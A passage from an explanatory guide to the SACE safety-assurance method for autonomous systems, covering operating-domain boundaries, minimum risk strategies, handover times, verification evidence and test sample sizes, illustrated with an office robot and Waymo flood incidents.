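The top claim, G7, concerns the whole operating context, including the operating scenarios, but the three claims below it mention only the ODM. The unlisted mirror scenario from Stage 1 puts the robot outside its context but still inside its ODM, so neither branch of the safety case covers it. A developer should record this gap as an assurance deficit.

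G7.1 also covers only the robot leaving the ODM, but a robot that wrongly detects that it is back inside is just as dangerous. The developer can address this error under G7.5.

### Recognising the boundary

No system can recognise its ODM boundary perfectly, so the developer has to choose an approximation that the system's sensors can support. Sometimes this means measuring a proxy. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose ODM sets a maximum rainfall. The car already has a rain sensor for its wipers, so it treats the switch to fast wiping as the boundary. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the ODM's limit. The developer would also have to show that the wipers still speed up in time when the sensor is old or dirty.

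A simplified boundary can also omit some of the original conditions. In another example, a drone can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but its simplified boundary is a single wind speed limit of 12 km/h. This limit keeps gusts within 20 km/h only if they never exceed about 1.7 times the average wind speed. In a light but very gusty wind, the drone could leave its ODM without detecting that it had done so.

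The safe limit for one condition can also depend on another. The guidance mentions a vehicle that can drive through fog in daytime if visibility is at least 10 metres and its speed is below 60 mph. At just under 60 mph, a car covers 10 metres in about 0.4 s. Unless it has sensors that work through fog, its maximum speed has to depend on the visibility. Some allowed ranges also have gaps, as with a tumour detection system that has enough training data only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. A check that the patient is between 40 and 85 would wrongly accept a 50-year-old.

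SACE requires the developer to consider at least four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each one, recognition can go wrong in three ways. The table shows them for the robot's light limit:

| Type of error | One direction | The other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Too early: the robot stops in a corridor that is still bright enough | Too late: the robot is at full speed when the camera starts missing people |
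| Accuracy | False positive: somebody's shadow falls on the sensor, and the robot stops for nothing | False negative: the robot is under a bright lamp, but the people ahead are in the dark |
| Hysteresis | State held too briefly: the robot stops and starts under a flickering light | State held too long: the robot stays parked in a doorway after the lights return |

Four situations and six errors make 24 combinations to check, so an assessor should be suspicious of a boundary assessment report that covers only the robot leaving its ODM too late.

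### Setting the robot's light limit

The robot's ODM requires at least 100 lux. Suppose its light sensor can be wrong by 10 lux in either direction, the light fades by up to 5 lux a second, and the robot takes 1 s to recognise a change. As before, the figures are illustrative.

A reading can be 10 lux too high, and the light can fall another 5 lux before the robot recognises the change. The trigger therefore has to be at least

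100 + 10 + (5 × 1) = 115 lux

The team chooses 120 lux, which leaves another 5 lux in case the sensor becomes less accurate with age. The robot can return to autonomous operation only after the sensor has read at least 150 lux for 10 s.

The 30 lux gap between the two thresholds prevents sensor error alone from taking the robot out of autonomous operation and back again. Under a constant light, the sensor's readings can vary by only 20 lux, from 10 too low to 10 too high. However, a robot that has stopped in a corridor with a steady 135 lux will never restart by itself, because its sensor reads at most 145. Somebody has to fetch it even though it is inside its ODM.

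The 120 lux trigger only ensures that the robot recognises the boundary before reaching it. If the robot responds by stopping from top speed on a wet floor, it needs another 2.9 s, during which the light can fall by 14.5 lux. In the worst case, it stops at 90.5 lux, after 1.9 s outside its ODM. To have the robot stationary before the light falls below 100 lux, a team would have to set the trigger at about 130 lux.

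The fading rate also has to include changes caused by the robot's own movement. If the light drops from 200 to 80 lux over 6 m of corridor, the light reaching a robot moving at 1.5 m/s falls by 30 lux a second, and even the minimum trigger rises to 140 lux. The sensor is also only a proxy, because it measures the light falling on the robot, while the camera has to detect somebody 7.3 m away who may be standing under a broken lamp.

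### When the lights fail at once

If a power cut turns off every light while the robot is moving at top speed on a wet floor, the robot takes 1 s to recognise the change, 0.4 s to respond and 2.5 s to brake. It travels 1.5 m, 0.6 m and 1.875 m in these three stages, for a total of about 4.0 m in 3.9 s.

No margin can prevent this if the light drops instantly from 300 lux to zero, because it passes 150, 120 and 115 lux at the same moment. A higher trigger would only make the robot stop more often on ordinary days.

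A person walking towards the robot covers another 5.9 m in the same 3.9 s. If the camera no longer works, the robot could therefore collide with someone who was up to 9.8 m away when the lights went out. Cutting the recognition time from 1 s to 0.2 s would save 1.2 m. A better solution is a lamp on the robot or a sensor that doesn't depend on the corridor lights, such as the lidar. The team has to design these measures in advance, because there is no time to do so once the lights are out.

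### Moving between four states

SACE models the crossings with four states, depending on whether the system is autonomous and whether it is inside the ODM:

| | Inside the ODM | Outside the ODM |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | State 1 | State 2 |
| Not autonomous | State 3 | State 4 |

From each state the system can move to three others, which makes 12 transitions. The right-hand column summarises the assessments by Hawkins and colleagues.

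| Transition | Office robot | SACE's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | The robot drives itself onto the loading ramp | Higher risk; should be temporary |
| 1 to 3 | A technician takes control in the corridor | Should be safe if handover succeeds in time |
| 1 to 4 | A technician takes control just as the robot reaches the ramp | Should be safe if handover succeeds in time |
| 2 to 1 | The robot reverses off the ramp by itself | Lower risk; verify it if the robot does this deliberately |
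| 2 to 3 | A technician takes control just as the robot leaves the ramp | Should be safe |
| 2 to 4 | A technician takes control on the ramp | Should be safe |
| 3 to 1 | The technician returns control in the corridor | Normal; should be safe |
| 3 to 2 | The technician pushes the robot onto the ramp, and it starts driving itself | **Should never happen** |
| 3 to 4 | The technician drives the robot from the corridor to the workshop | Should be safe |
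| 4 to 1 | The technician brings the robot back, and it resumes deliveries as it enters the corridor | Normal; should be safe |
| 4 to 2 | The technician lets go of the controls on the ramp, and the robot resumes its delivery | **Should never happen** |
| 4 to 3 | The technician drives the robot back into the corridor | Should be safe |

Hawkins and colleagues attribute the two forbidden transitions to errors in detection or processing. They could also result from a human mistake, such as pressing "resume" in the wrong place. The robot should therefore not start unless it has positive evidence that it is inside its ODM. The diagram in the guidance shows only eight of the 12 transitions, and the four it leaves out include the one from 3 to 2, so a developer should work from the table.

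Some of the reassuring entries also need conditions. Moving from state 2 to state 4 is safe only if somebody takes control. A robot that switches off its autonomy on a ramp, with nobody holding it, might roll away.

The model also leaves out which state the system believes it is in. A robot that is in state 2 but believes it is in state 1 will carry on as normal, whereas one that recognises state 2 can respond. The team should analyse these two cases separately, as with the real and believed states in Stage 2.

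Frequent moves in and out of the defined context create further problems. In another of the guidance's examples, a ship can navigate by itself only where the channel is wide enough, so on a seaway of varying width it repeatedly hands control to the crew and takes it back. The ship could keep control where the channel is too narrow, or give up control in a wide stretch when the crew aren't ready.

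### Choosing a minimum risk strategy

A minimum risk strategy specifies how the system should behave outside its ODM to keep the risk as low as possible. Hawkins and colleagues discuss returning to the ODM, switching to a safe mode and handing control to a person. Stopping is another option, and the obvious one for most ground vehicles.

| Strategy | Example | Main weakness | Office robot in a dark corridor |
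|---|---|---|---|
| Return inside the ODM | A submersible that has gone too deep rises | May be impossible, as when a storm covers the whole city | Creeps back to the last lit stretch |
| Stop | A driverless taxi halts in front of floodwater | May block other people or leave the system somewhere dangerous | Stops against a wall, away from doors |
| Safe mode | A satellite turns its solar panels to the Sun and listens for commands | On Earth, the system also has to protect the people around it | Switches on a lamp and keeps its brakes on until help arrives |
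| Hand over to a person | A ship's crew takes the helm | The person may be absent, slow or unprepared | Asks a technician to drive it away |

The best strategy for the robot probably combines several of these. It could slow down using its lidar, move to the side, stop, turn on its lamp and call for help. Stopping immediately would be simpler, but if the power cut led to an evacuation, the robot would be in the way.

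The choice also depends on which risks each stakeholder will accept and manage, and SACE requires this information as an input to the strategy. If the building's owner keeps a technician on call, stopping and waiting may be acceptable. Without one, the robot could block a corridor all night. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who judge whether a risk is acceptable often aren't the people exposed to it. With a driverless car, engineers make the judgement, but passengers and other road users may get hurt. In the office, somebody using a wheelchair may be unable to get past a stopped robot that the engineers consider safe. The team should record who accepted each risk and tell the people exposed to it.

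(The labels in this part of the guidance are unreliable. In the list of outputs, [MM] is the strategy and [NN] its justification, but the text of the activity swaps them.)

### Waymo's cars and flooded roads

The guidance gives flash flooding as an example of conditions that put a driverless car outside its ODM without warning. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, and that the water swept the car into a creek.

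In SACE's terms, the car recognised the danger but had the wrong strategy. SFist suggests Waymo probably overcorrected for earlier cars that stopped in traffic for small puddles.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow their "approved scope of operation", excluding more of the conditions in which they might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. The previous scope therefore seems to have included some of these conditions, so the car may have been within its approved limits until it reached the water.

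The remedy relied partly on proxies for water on the road, such as weather alerts, and these failed in Atlanta on 20 May. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that an empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning and before Waymo's own triggers took effect. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Waymo describes the alerts as only one of its inputs. The company didn't answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, which a weather alert would not reveal.

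A passenger's journey that day shows that pulling over reduces risk only if the system can tell whether the place it has chosen is safe. Her taxi tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, so a member of staff had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and later got stuck a third time under a bridge. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the trip, which should have taken about 20 minutes, took two and a half hours.

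Waymo's cars did stop during the flooding in San Francisco on 18 November. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that halted in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (Infobae, 2026) reports that at least five cars were stranded, according to the mayor, and that staff took half an hour to move one of them remotely. Stopping may well have been safer for the passengers than driving on, but it put some of the burden on other drivers, and possibly on emergency crews, who had no part in choosing the strategy.

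Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Pausing avoids the need to recognise floodwater on the road, as long as the forecast is right.

Sensors cannot measure every boundary. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that can drive itself only on motorways and must recognise when lane closures divert it onto a minor road. Waymo has had similar difficulty with signs and closures, and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed motorway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

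### How long a handover takes

Hawkins and colleagues warn that a driver can take around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's position in the lane after taking over from automation. One of the two studies they cite, *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), used a driving simulator at the University of Leeds.

Experienced drivers travelled along a simulated three-lane motorway with a 70 mph limit while the automation steered and controlled the speed. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for at least 10 s. Merat and colleagues divided the first minute of manual driving into five-second periods and measured steering, lane position and where the drivers looked. (They report 46 participants, missing data from 12 and results for "the remaining 37", but 46 − 12 is 34.)

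Drivers took around 10 s to resume control. They then made exaggerated steering corrections for another 10 to 15 s, and their control of the car became stable after 35 to 40 s. SACE's figure is the lower end of that 35 to 40 s range. It measures the time drivers took to steer steadily, so a developer shouldn't use it as a reaction time. At 70 mph, a car covers about 310 m in 10 s and 1.25 km in 40 s.

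Drivers steered better when the automation switched off at regular, predictable intervals than when it switched off because they had been looking away. In the second case, their attention remained erratic for up to 40 s. All the participants had used the simulator and its automation before, and the results cover only the first handover in each drive, on gentle curves. Someone new to the system could need longer, particularly on a more difficult road.

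Other simulator experiments also suggest that notice and distraction affect how well drivers take back control. In one with 16 participants, drivers controlled their speed better and understood the situation better after 50 s of notice than after 5 s. In another, with 26 participants, drivers took longer to resume control if they had been reading a newspaper than if they had been monitoring the system. Small simulator experiments like these don't establish a handover time that is safe for every driver. A developer should test the actual handover with a range of likely users and design for the slow ones, because a handover time based on the average would be too short for many people.

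Even 10 s is far too long to wait in a sudden flood, because a car at 40 mph travels about 180 m in that time. The car has to stop or avoid the water by itself and can ask for help only afterwards.

The office robot should also stop before calling a technician when the lights fail, so that a slow handover causes an obstruction rather than a collision. But a power cut affects every robot in the building. If there are 20 and a technician needs three minutes for each, the last one waits an hour. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars all sent staff requests for guidance at once at intersections without working traffic lights, and the company said this overwhelmed its staff, according to SFist. SACE covers one system at a time, so a team could easily argue that one technician is enough for one robot without considering whether one is enough for all 20.

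Hawkins and colleagues identify other difficulties with relying on people:

- Monitoring a system that rarely needs help is boring, so people often miss the moment when they should intervene.
- Operators get little practice and lose their skills, but the handovers tend to come in difficult conditions.
- An operator who misunderstands what the system is doing may override a safe action.
- It may be unclear whether the person or the system is in control.

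For example, a technician who finds the robot creeping towards a wall in the dark might assume it is faulty and push it back into the middle of the corridor.

### Conditions nobody foresaw

To argue for safety outside the ODM, the developer describes the important features of the environment there and analyses potentially hazardous scenarios. For example, a drone's team might consider a storm blowing the drone out to sea, where its usual emergency landing would put it in the water. Hawkins and colleagues concede that this description won't be exhaustive, because a team can't analyse situations it hasn't thought of.

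Taken literally, then, nobody can prove G7. The ODM has limits, but the conditions outside it don't, and G7 covers all of them.

A team can still make an argument that doesn't depend on predicting every condition. The most useful step is to make the robot check that it is inside its ODM, and not only look for specific signs that it is outside. For example, the robot might check for enough light, a level floor and surroundings that match its map. If a burst pipe brings down part of the ceiling, one of these checks will probably fail, even if nobody thought of burst pipes. This works only if the unforeseen condition changes something the robot measures, so the robot might still pass every check when there is smooth, clear water on the floor.

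The robot also needs a default response that relies on as few assumptions as possible. Slowing down is usually a good start. But no default is safe everywhere, as the taxi in the flooded car park shows.

Limiting the time spent outside the ODM also helps, and Hawkins and colleagues expect this time to be short. If the robot spends 30 s of an eight-hour day outside its ODM, that is about 0.1% of its working time. Even if it were 100 times as dangerous outside, its overall risk would rise by only about 10%. A serious weakness of this calculation is that the robot can record only the excursions it detects. It might log 30 s a day and spend another ten minutes in dim corridors without detecting that it has left its ODM. The factor of 100 is also a guess, because nobody can measure the danger of unidentified conditions.

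A defensible version of G7 would therefore list the conditions outside the defined context that the team analysed, the checks that should catch others, and the default response. It would record everything else as an assurance deficit. An assessor can test this by picking an unlisted condition, such as smoke from burnt food or packing beads spilled across the floor, and asking which check would catch it and what the robot would do next.

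## Verifying the system and judging the evidence

In Stage 8, the developer produces evidence that the system satisfies its safety requirements. This evidence supports claim G8 of the tier pattern, so the developer may have to produce it for single components, sub-systems and the whole system.

### Strategy, plan, log and results

The July 2026 version of SACE requires four documents. The robot's figures are illustrative, as before.

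| Document | What it must contain | For the office robot |
|---|---|---|
| Verification strategy | The general approach, and why the activities together are adequate | Prove the stopping rule, simulate encounters with people, and test the real robot's brakes and sensors |
| Verification plan | The specific activities, including test cases, required results, environment and tools, and why they are sufficient | 30 stops from top speed on a wet floor, each at least 0.5 m from an approaching dummy |
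| Verification log | What people actually did, when, and who did it, plus problems, fixes and decisions made along the way | Four stops repeated after a wheel sensor came loose |
| Verification results | The outcomes, compared with the safety requirements and explained where necessary | Smallest gap 0.54 m |

In the last entry, if the testers could measure the gap only to within 5 cm, the true value might have been 0.49 m, which would be a failure.

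The 2022 version by Hawkins and colleagues had no separate plan. The developer described the intended activities in the log, carried them out, and then cited the same log as evidence. An assessor can now compare the plan with the log. If the plan specifies 30 stops and the log lists 34, the assessor can ask why the team repeated four. Repeating every stop after a sensor fault is reasonable, but repeating only the stops that failed would make the 30 passes almost worthless as evidence.

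The 2026 version also adds a claim that the team carried out the tests or proofs in a trustworthy manner, and asks for an explicit justification of any simulator. These are improvements, but SACE doesn't require the team to finish the plan before testing starts. Stage 8 also doesn't require testers to be independent of the developers, although Stage 5 requires this of design reviewers. An assessor should check that the plan is dated before the first entry in the log.

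(The revision left some errors behind. The written explanation still tells developers to use claim G8.2 for testing and G8.6 for formal verification, as in 2022. In the new diagrams, testing is G8.1 and formal verification is G8.2, while G8.6 concerns the test platform.)

### Testing, simulation or proof

In the verification strategy, the developer chooses testing, formal verification or both. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of the system always has certain properties. Simulation counts as testing.

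| Method | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the real system | The evidence comes from the robot itself, possibly in the building where it will work | Nobody can test every situation |
| Simulation | The team can start early and run rare or dangerous situations cheaply | The simulator may differ from the real world |
| Formal verification | The result covers everything in the model | The model or the property may be wrong |

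A team can also connect real components to a simulator. For example, the robot's actual camera could supply the pictures while the simulator moves a virtual robot. This makes the input more realistic, but doesn't show how the real robot brakes.

The argument patterns for tests and proofs have similar claims:

| What the developer has to show | Testing | Formal verification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
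| The result was good | G8.3: the system passed the test cases | G8.7: the properties hold in the model | Results |
| The work was sufficient | G8.4: the test cases are enough to demonstrate the requirement in the operating context | G8.10: the properties capture the requirement's intent | Plan |
| The setting was realistic | G8.6: the test platform represents the target system | G8.11: the model represents the system and its environment | Plan |
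| The process was trustworthy | G8.5: suitable people and tools, and a rigorous process | G8.9: the same for the analysis | Log |

The evidence for realism is the weakest part of both patterns. A plan can explain only why a simulator ought to be realistic, so the developer should also cite measurements comparing simulated and real tests to show that it is.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared simulated and real pictures for three neural networks that steer a car using a camera. They matched 92 simulated drives with similar stretches of real driving. For two of the networks, the average steering error on simulated and real pictures differed by less than 2.5° in about 96% of the pairs, but for the third network this was true of only 66%. The same simulator can therefore be realistic enough for one component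 but not for another. The real pictures showed only sunny weather, so the comparison provides no evidence about whether simulated rain or snow is realistic enough.

### A correct proof and a collision

Hawkins and colleagues advise developers to use formal methods cautiously for autonomous systems and to combine them with testing, because a model needs simplifications and assumptions that are hard to justify for a complicated system in a complex environment.

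Suppose the robot's engineers want to prove that it stops in time for somebody walking towards it. They model a straight corridor with these assumptions:

- The robot and the person each move at no more than 1.5 m/s.
- The robot detects the person at least 7.4 m away.
- It starts braking within 0.4 s.
- It brakes at 0.6 m/s² or more.

The property to prove is that the person is at least 0.5 m from the robot's front bumper when the robot comes to rest. In the worst case from Stage 3, the robot travels 2.475 m and the person 4.35 m, which leaves

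7.4 − 2.475 − 4.35 = 0.575 m

Every other permitted combination leaves at least as much room, so the property holds for every speed and braking rate in the model, which is more than any number of tests could cover.

A cleaner mops the corridor with detergent, so the robot can brake at only 0.4 m/s². It needs 3.4 m and 4.15 s to stop, and an approaching person covers 6.2 m in that time. Together they need 9.6 m but have only 7.4 m, so the robot hits the person at about 0.5 m/s. The proof is still correct, but claim G8.11 is false because the model doesn't represent the floor.

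Claim G8.10 can fail too. If the robot carries a poster tube that sticks out 0.6 m beyond its bumper, the tube will touch the person even on a floor where the brakes work as expected. The property holds, but it doesn't capture what the requirement's writers meant by stopping 0.5 m away.

Testing could reveal both problems, so the advice from Hawkins and colleagues is sound. But testing helps only if it checks the proof's assumptions. If the testers wet the floor with clean water and load the robot with small boxes, the results will match the proof and the team will miss both problems.

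Proof and testing work best when they cover different things. Once the engineers have proved the stopping rule, the testers don't need to try every speed. They can test the braking, response time and detection distance that the engineers assumed in the proof, as well as loads and floors that the engineers may not have considered.

### Four questions about coverage

For tests, the developer has to justify in the plan why the test cases provide enough coverage. SACE asks about four kinds:

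| Coverage of | What SACE asks | Example of a gap for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Does each requirement at this tier have test cases? | The team tests stopping for people but never the speed limit at doorways |
| ODM | Do the tests include enough of the range of each feature, and enough combinations? | The team tests wet floors and full loads, but never together |
| Operating scenarios | Do the tests cover enough of the possible scenarios? | Every test is in a straight corridor, with no blind corners |
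| Edge cases | Do the tests include enough rare, hard-to-predict situations that could have serious consequences? | Nobody tries a mirror, a crawling child or a power cut |

Full coverage of the requirements is easy to achieve and proves little on its own. Stopping once in front of a stationary dummy counts as a test of the 0.5 m requirement, even though the robot might still hit a walking person.

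Combinations of conditions are harder to test. Ul Haq and colleagues described driving conditions with 32 attributes, such as weather, road type and vehicle speed, which had more than 2³² combinations. At 20 minutes per simulation, running them all on one computer would take more than 160,000 years. They instead used pairwise testing, in which every pair of values appears together in at least one test, and needed only 90 scenarios.

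For the robot, a few dozen tests could cover every pair of values found in the 65,536 combinations from the Stage 1 example. But these tests can miss problems that appear only when three conditions occur together. The robot might stop safely on a wet floor with a full load, and on a wet floor in dim light, but not under all three conditions at once. A sensible plan would therefore test pairs of values for most elements and every combination of the few elements that affect braking or detection.

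SACE sets no numerical threshold for any of the four kinds of coverage, so an assessor has to judge the team's reasons for considering its coverage sufficient. Hawkins and colleagues say the challenges of testing autonomous systems include missing standards, unpredictable environments, complexity and the difficulty of obtaining good data.

### How many encounters are enough

Coverage tests can show that the robot handles a mirror, but not how often it fails in normal use. To estimate the failure rate, the team needs a random sample of the encounters the robot will have. A coverage test suite is a poor sample because it deliberately includes difficult situations far more often than the robot would normally meet them.

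Suppose the robot fails in a proportion *p* of encounters. It succeeds in any one of them with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability of *n* independent successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below a limit *p*, the team needs a test that a robot with exactly that failure rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

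*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For small rates, this is roughly 3/*p*. The table gives the result for two rates from the discussion of learned components: the detector's allowance when an independent lidar backs it up, and the whole robot's allowance.

| Claim | Encounters needed with no failures | Time at 20 encounters an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses fewer than 5 in 1,000 | 598 | About 30 hours |
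| Robot fails in fewer than 5 in a million | About 599,000 | About 30,000 hours |

The second test would take one robot 15 years at 2,000 hours a year. Ten robots could finish it in a year and a half, but only if they were identical and nobody changed their software. After an update, the team would have to start again or argue that the update couldn't have affected the result.

Simulation is faster. At a minute each, 599,000 encounters would take one computer about 416 days, or 100 computers just over four days. But the result applies only to the simulated robot. If the simulator makes black coats slightly too easy for the lidar to detect, the robot could pass every simulated encounter and still fail regularly in the office.

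For comparison, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for the safety protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Reaching 99% confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests, and the formula above gives about 46,000. The robot's target is 20 times stricter per encounter because the robot has 20 encounters an hour, whereas a reactor rarely needs its protection system.

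A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. A detector that misses 4 in 1,000 meets its requirement but has only a 9% chance of getting through 598 encounters without a miss. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true miss rate below about 1.8 in 10,000.

The team could plan a longer test of 947 encounters that allows one miss, but it must choose this test in advance. If it planned for 598 encounters and extended the test to 947 only after seeing one miss, a detector that misses exactly 5 in 1,000 would pass this two-step test about 7.6% of the time, compared with the intended 5%. The separate plan and log introduced in 2026 make such a change easier to detect.

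The formula also doesn't account for what the team knew beforehand. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes a Bayesian alternative in which the assessor starts with a limited statement, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is below some value. The calculation then uses the set of prior beliefs that gives the least confidence in the final claim, among those that fit the statement. Strong prior evidence can reduce the testing needed, but the team has to justify it.

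*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers an assessor who uses this approach, reaches 95% confidence and then observes one failure. Under one of its four theorems, no number of later successes can restore that confidence. Under the other three, a finite number can, so whether the assessor can regain confidence depends on the assumptions chosen.

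### What counts as an independent, representative encounter

The 598 encounters are independent only if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. A hundred pictures of the same person walking down a corridor count as one encounter.

Even separate encounters can be too similar. Suppose 20 employees each walk towards the robot 30 times, making 600 encounters, but whether the detector misses someone depends entirely on their height and clothes. The team has then effectively tested only 20 cases. If there are no misses, the formula rules out only a miss rate above about 14% of people, which is far above 5 in 1,000.

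The sample must also resemble normal use. If 1% of the robot's encounters are with people in black coats, and the detector always misses them, its miss rate is at least 10 in 1,000, twice the limit. A trial in July might include no coats. The team could spread the trial across seasons, times of day and parts of the building, or deliberately test each group and weight the results by how often the robot will encounter that group.

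Using two sensors doesn't avoid the need for large samples. The detector's allowance of 5 misses in 1,000 depends on the lidar missing no more than 1 in 1,000 of the objects that the detector misses. To show this with 95% confidence, the team needs a sample of 2,995 objects that the detector missed, and the lidar must detect all of them. If the detector misses 5 in 1,000 objects, collecting that sample takes about 599,000 encounters, as many as testing the whole robot directly would take.

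The team can save time by running the detector on recorded pictures, finding the objects it misses, and placing similar objects in front of the lidar. It then has to show that these objects are typical of the detector's misses in the building, because tests with cardboard boxes would provide little evidence about whether the lidar detects people in black coats.

### Why good component results aren't enough

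A component test usually uses fixed inputs, but in the finished robot, a component's outputs affect its later inputs. If the detector places a person slightly too far to the left, the robot steers right, the camera turns with it, and the next picture differs from the one in the test set.

Ul Haq and colleagues measured the effect of this feedback with their three steering networks. They tested each network on recorded pictures from 90 simulated scenarios, then let it drive the car in the same scenarios. Depending on the network, the result was acceptable in one test but not the other in 45.5% to 63.3% of scenarios. In all but two of these cases, the acceptable result came from the test on recorded pictures. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1° in every picture, but the small errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane.

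The networks were open-source models from a public competition and the driving was simulated, so these percentages don't predict how often the tests would disagree for a modern commercial system. But errors accumulate regardless of the network's age.

Component errors can also be harmless. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, took 100 simulated drives that had gone well and added random errors to the output of one part of the driving system at a time. Moderate errors in perception caused failures in 6% of runs on average, compared with 15% for planning and 17% for prediction. They also examined 363 collisions found by two existing test tools and couldn't attribute about two thirds of them to a single part, typically because several parts had made errors beforehand. A team therefore can't calculate the system's failure rate by adding up the error rates of its components.

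Better component measures help, but only to a limited extent. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares driving models' published scores on fixed recordings with their scores when controlling a simulated car. For seven models, the distance between the predicted path and the human driver's path had no significant relationship with the simulated driving score. For eight models, a measure that accounts for collisions and progress produced a ranking similar to that of the simulated driving score, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

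The model with the best collision results on recordings came only fifth when it controlled the car. The driving score also penalises slow driving, so this ranking doesn't show that the model was less safe. An assessor should look at collisions separately from any combined score. The samples are also small, and the models came from different papers.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in which the surroundings react to the vehicle. For the robot, this would mean testing on corridor footage and in a simulator where people step aside, stop or change direction.

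### Tests that need the assembled robot

Some evidence can come only from the complete system:

| Test of the whole robot | What separate component tests could miss |
|---|---|
| Measure the time from a person coming within range to the wheels slowing | Delays in messages, or software competing for the same computer |
| Stop repeatedly on a wet floor with a full load | The front dips under braking and tilts the camera towards the floor |
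| Block the camera while the robot is moving | The monitor detects the fault, but the brakes receive its command too late |
| Start both motors on a low battery | The voltage drops and the camera restarts |
| Drive among people who don't know the test plan | People step aside, crowd round the robot or try to race it |

The team should use dummies for the tests most likely to cause a collision, and supervise any trial that involves people. It also needs to test how the system responds outside the ODM, which Stage 7 covers in a separate verification report.

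Read by itself, SACE's tier pattern would let a developer support the requirement "stop at least 0.5 m from a person" with evidence about only the camera, planner and brakes, even though SACE expects verification at every level of integration. An assessor should therefore reject a safety case unless it includes tests of the assembled robot for every requirement in the SOC.

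## Using SACE on real projects and assessing the result

Few teams have published an account of using SACE. The main accounts cover a demonstrator, a robot with hypothetical AI, and a railway system that doesn't exist yet. They provide more evidence about what applying SACE is like than about whether the resulting systems are safe.

### An underwater vehicle

*The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (King and Nair, 2025) describes applying SACE to an engineering demonstrator in a fast-moving defence programme. The demonstrator's designers used model-based engineering, which keeps a design in linked digital models instead of separate documents. The team decided to use the same approach for the assurance case. They combined SACE, which gave the autonomy argument a clear structure, with model-based safety assurance, which ties safety information to the design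 models.

Combining the two can make it easier to keep a safety case consistent. SACE has 51 labels for its documents and argument patterns, and ten of the outputs of Stages 4 to 6 recur at every tier, so a design with three tiers has 30 of these outputs that must agree. If somebody replaces the office robot's camera, the team can use a linked model to find which requirements and analyses depend on it, instead of searching through separate documents.

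King and Nair already knew of both methods, but from the start they struggled to find evidence of anyone using them on real projects, particularly in defence. They accepted that they would have to plan and define for themselves how to apply SACE. A year earlier, Mulvana and colleagues had credited SACE with a track record in medicine, aerospace and the car industry, but they named no projects, and King and Nair's difficulty in finding examples makes that claim hard to rely on.

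### The nuclear glovebox

Mulvana and colleagues wrote their safety case for a robotic glovebox as an experiment for a "regulatory sandbox" in which Britain's nuclear regulator explores how developers might argue that AI is safe. They had completed Stages 1 and 2 when they published, so their account doesn't cover the design, the failure analysis or the tests.

The team's experience confirmed earlier advice that this work is heavily iterative, because the capabilities, the ODM and the operating scenarios all affect each other. A small change in one document would force the team to start again on another that was already mature. The team logged every change and its reason, and used the log in the validation reports, so the work wasn't wasted. A developer who plans Stage 1 as three documents written one after another will probably underestimate how long it takes.

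The team also had to decide what counts as an operating scenario. It left out equipment failures, which belong in a failure modes and effects analysis, and outcomes such as "the robot collides with an object", which come from the decision analysis. The office robot's developers could use the same rule, treating "the robot passes somebody in a corridor" as an operating scenario, "the camera fails" as a failure and "the robot hits somebody" as an outcome.

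They point out that few autonomous systems start from a blank slate, especially in the nuclear industry, and that taking existing hardware into account early could reduce the number of scenarios to analyse. They also warn that choosing hardware before identifying the hazardous scenarios can lead to poor designs. A team can act on both points by treating the equipment it already has as given and waiting for the analysis before choosing anything new. For example, if the office already owns robots with a camera at a fixed height, the team should use that height from the beginning, but it shouldn't choose an ultrasonic sensor until the analysis has shown why the robot needs one.

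### A railway system at concept stage

Hunter and colleagues developed SACRED, their railway adaptation of SACE, with support from Siemens Mobility. Their example is a proposed driverless light-rail system in Berlin, and they concentrate on detecting obstacles with cameras at the front of the train. They want to find out whether such a system is feasible before anyone invests heavily in it.

SACRED has seven steps, and the order differs from SACE:

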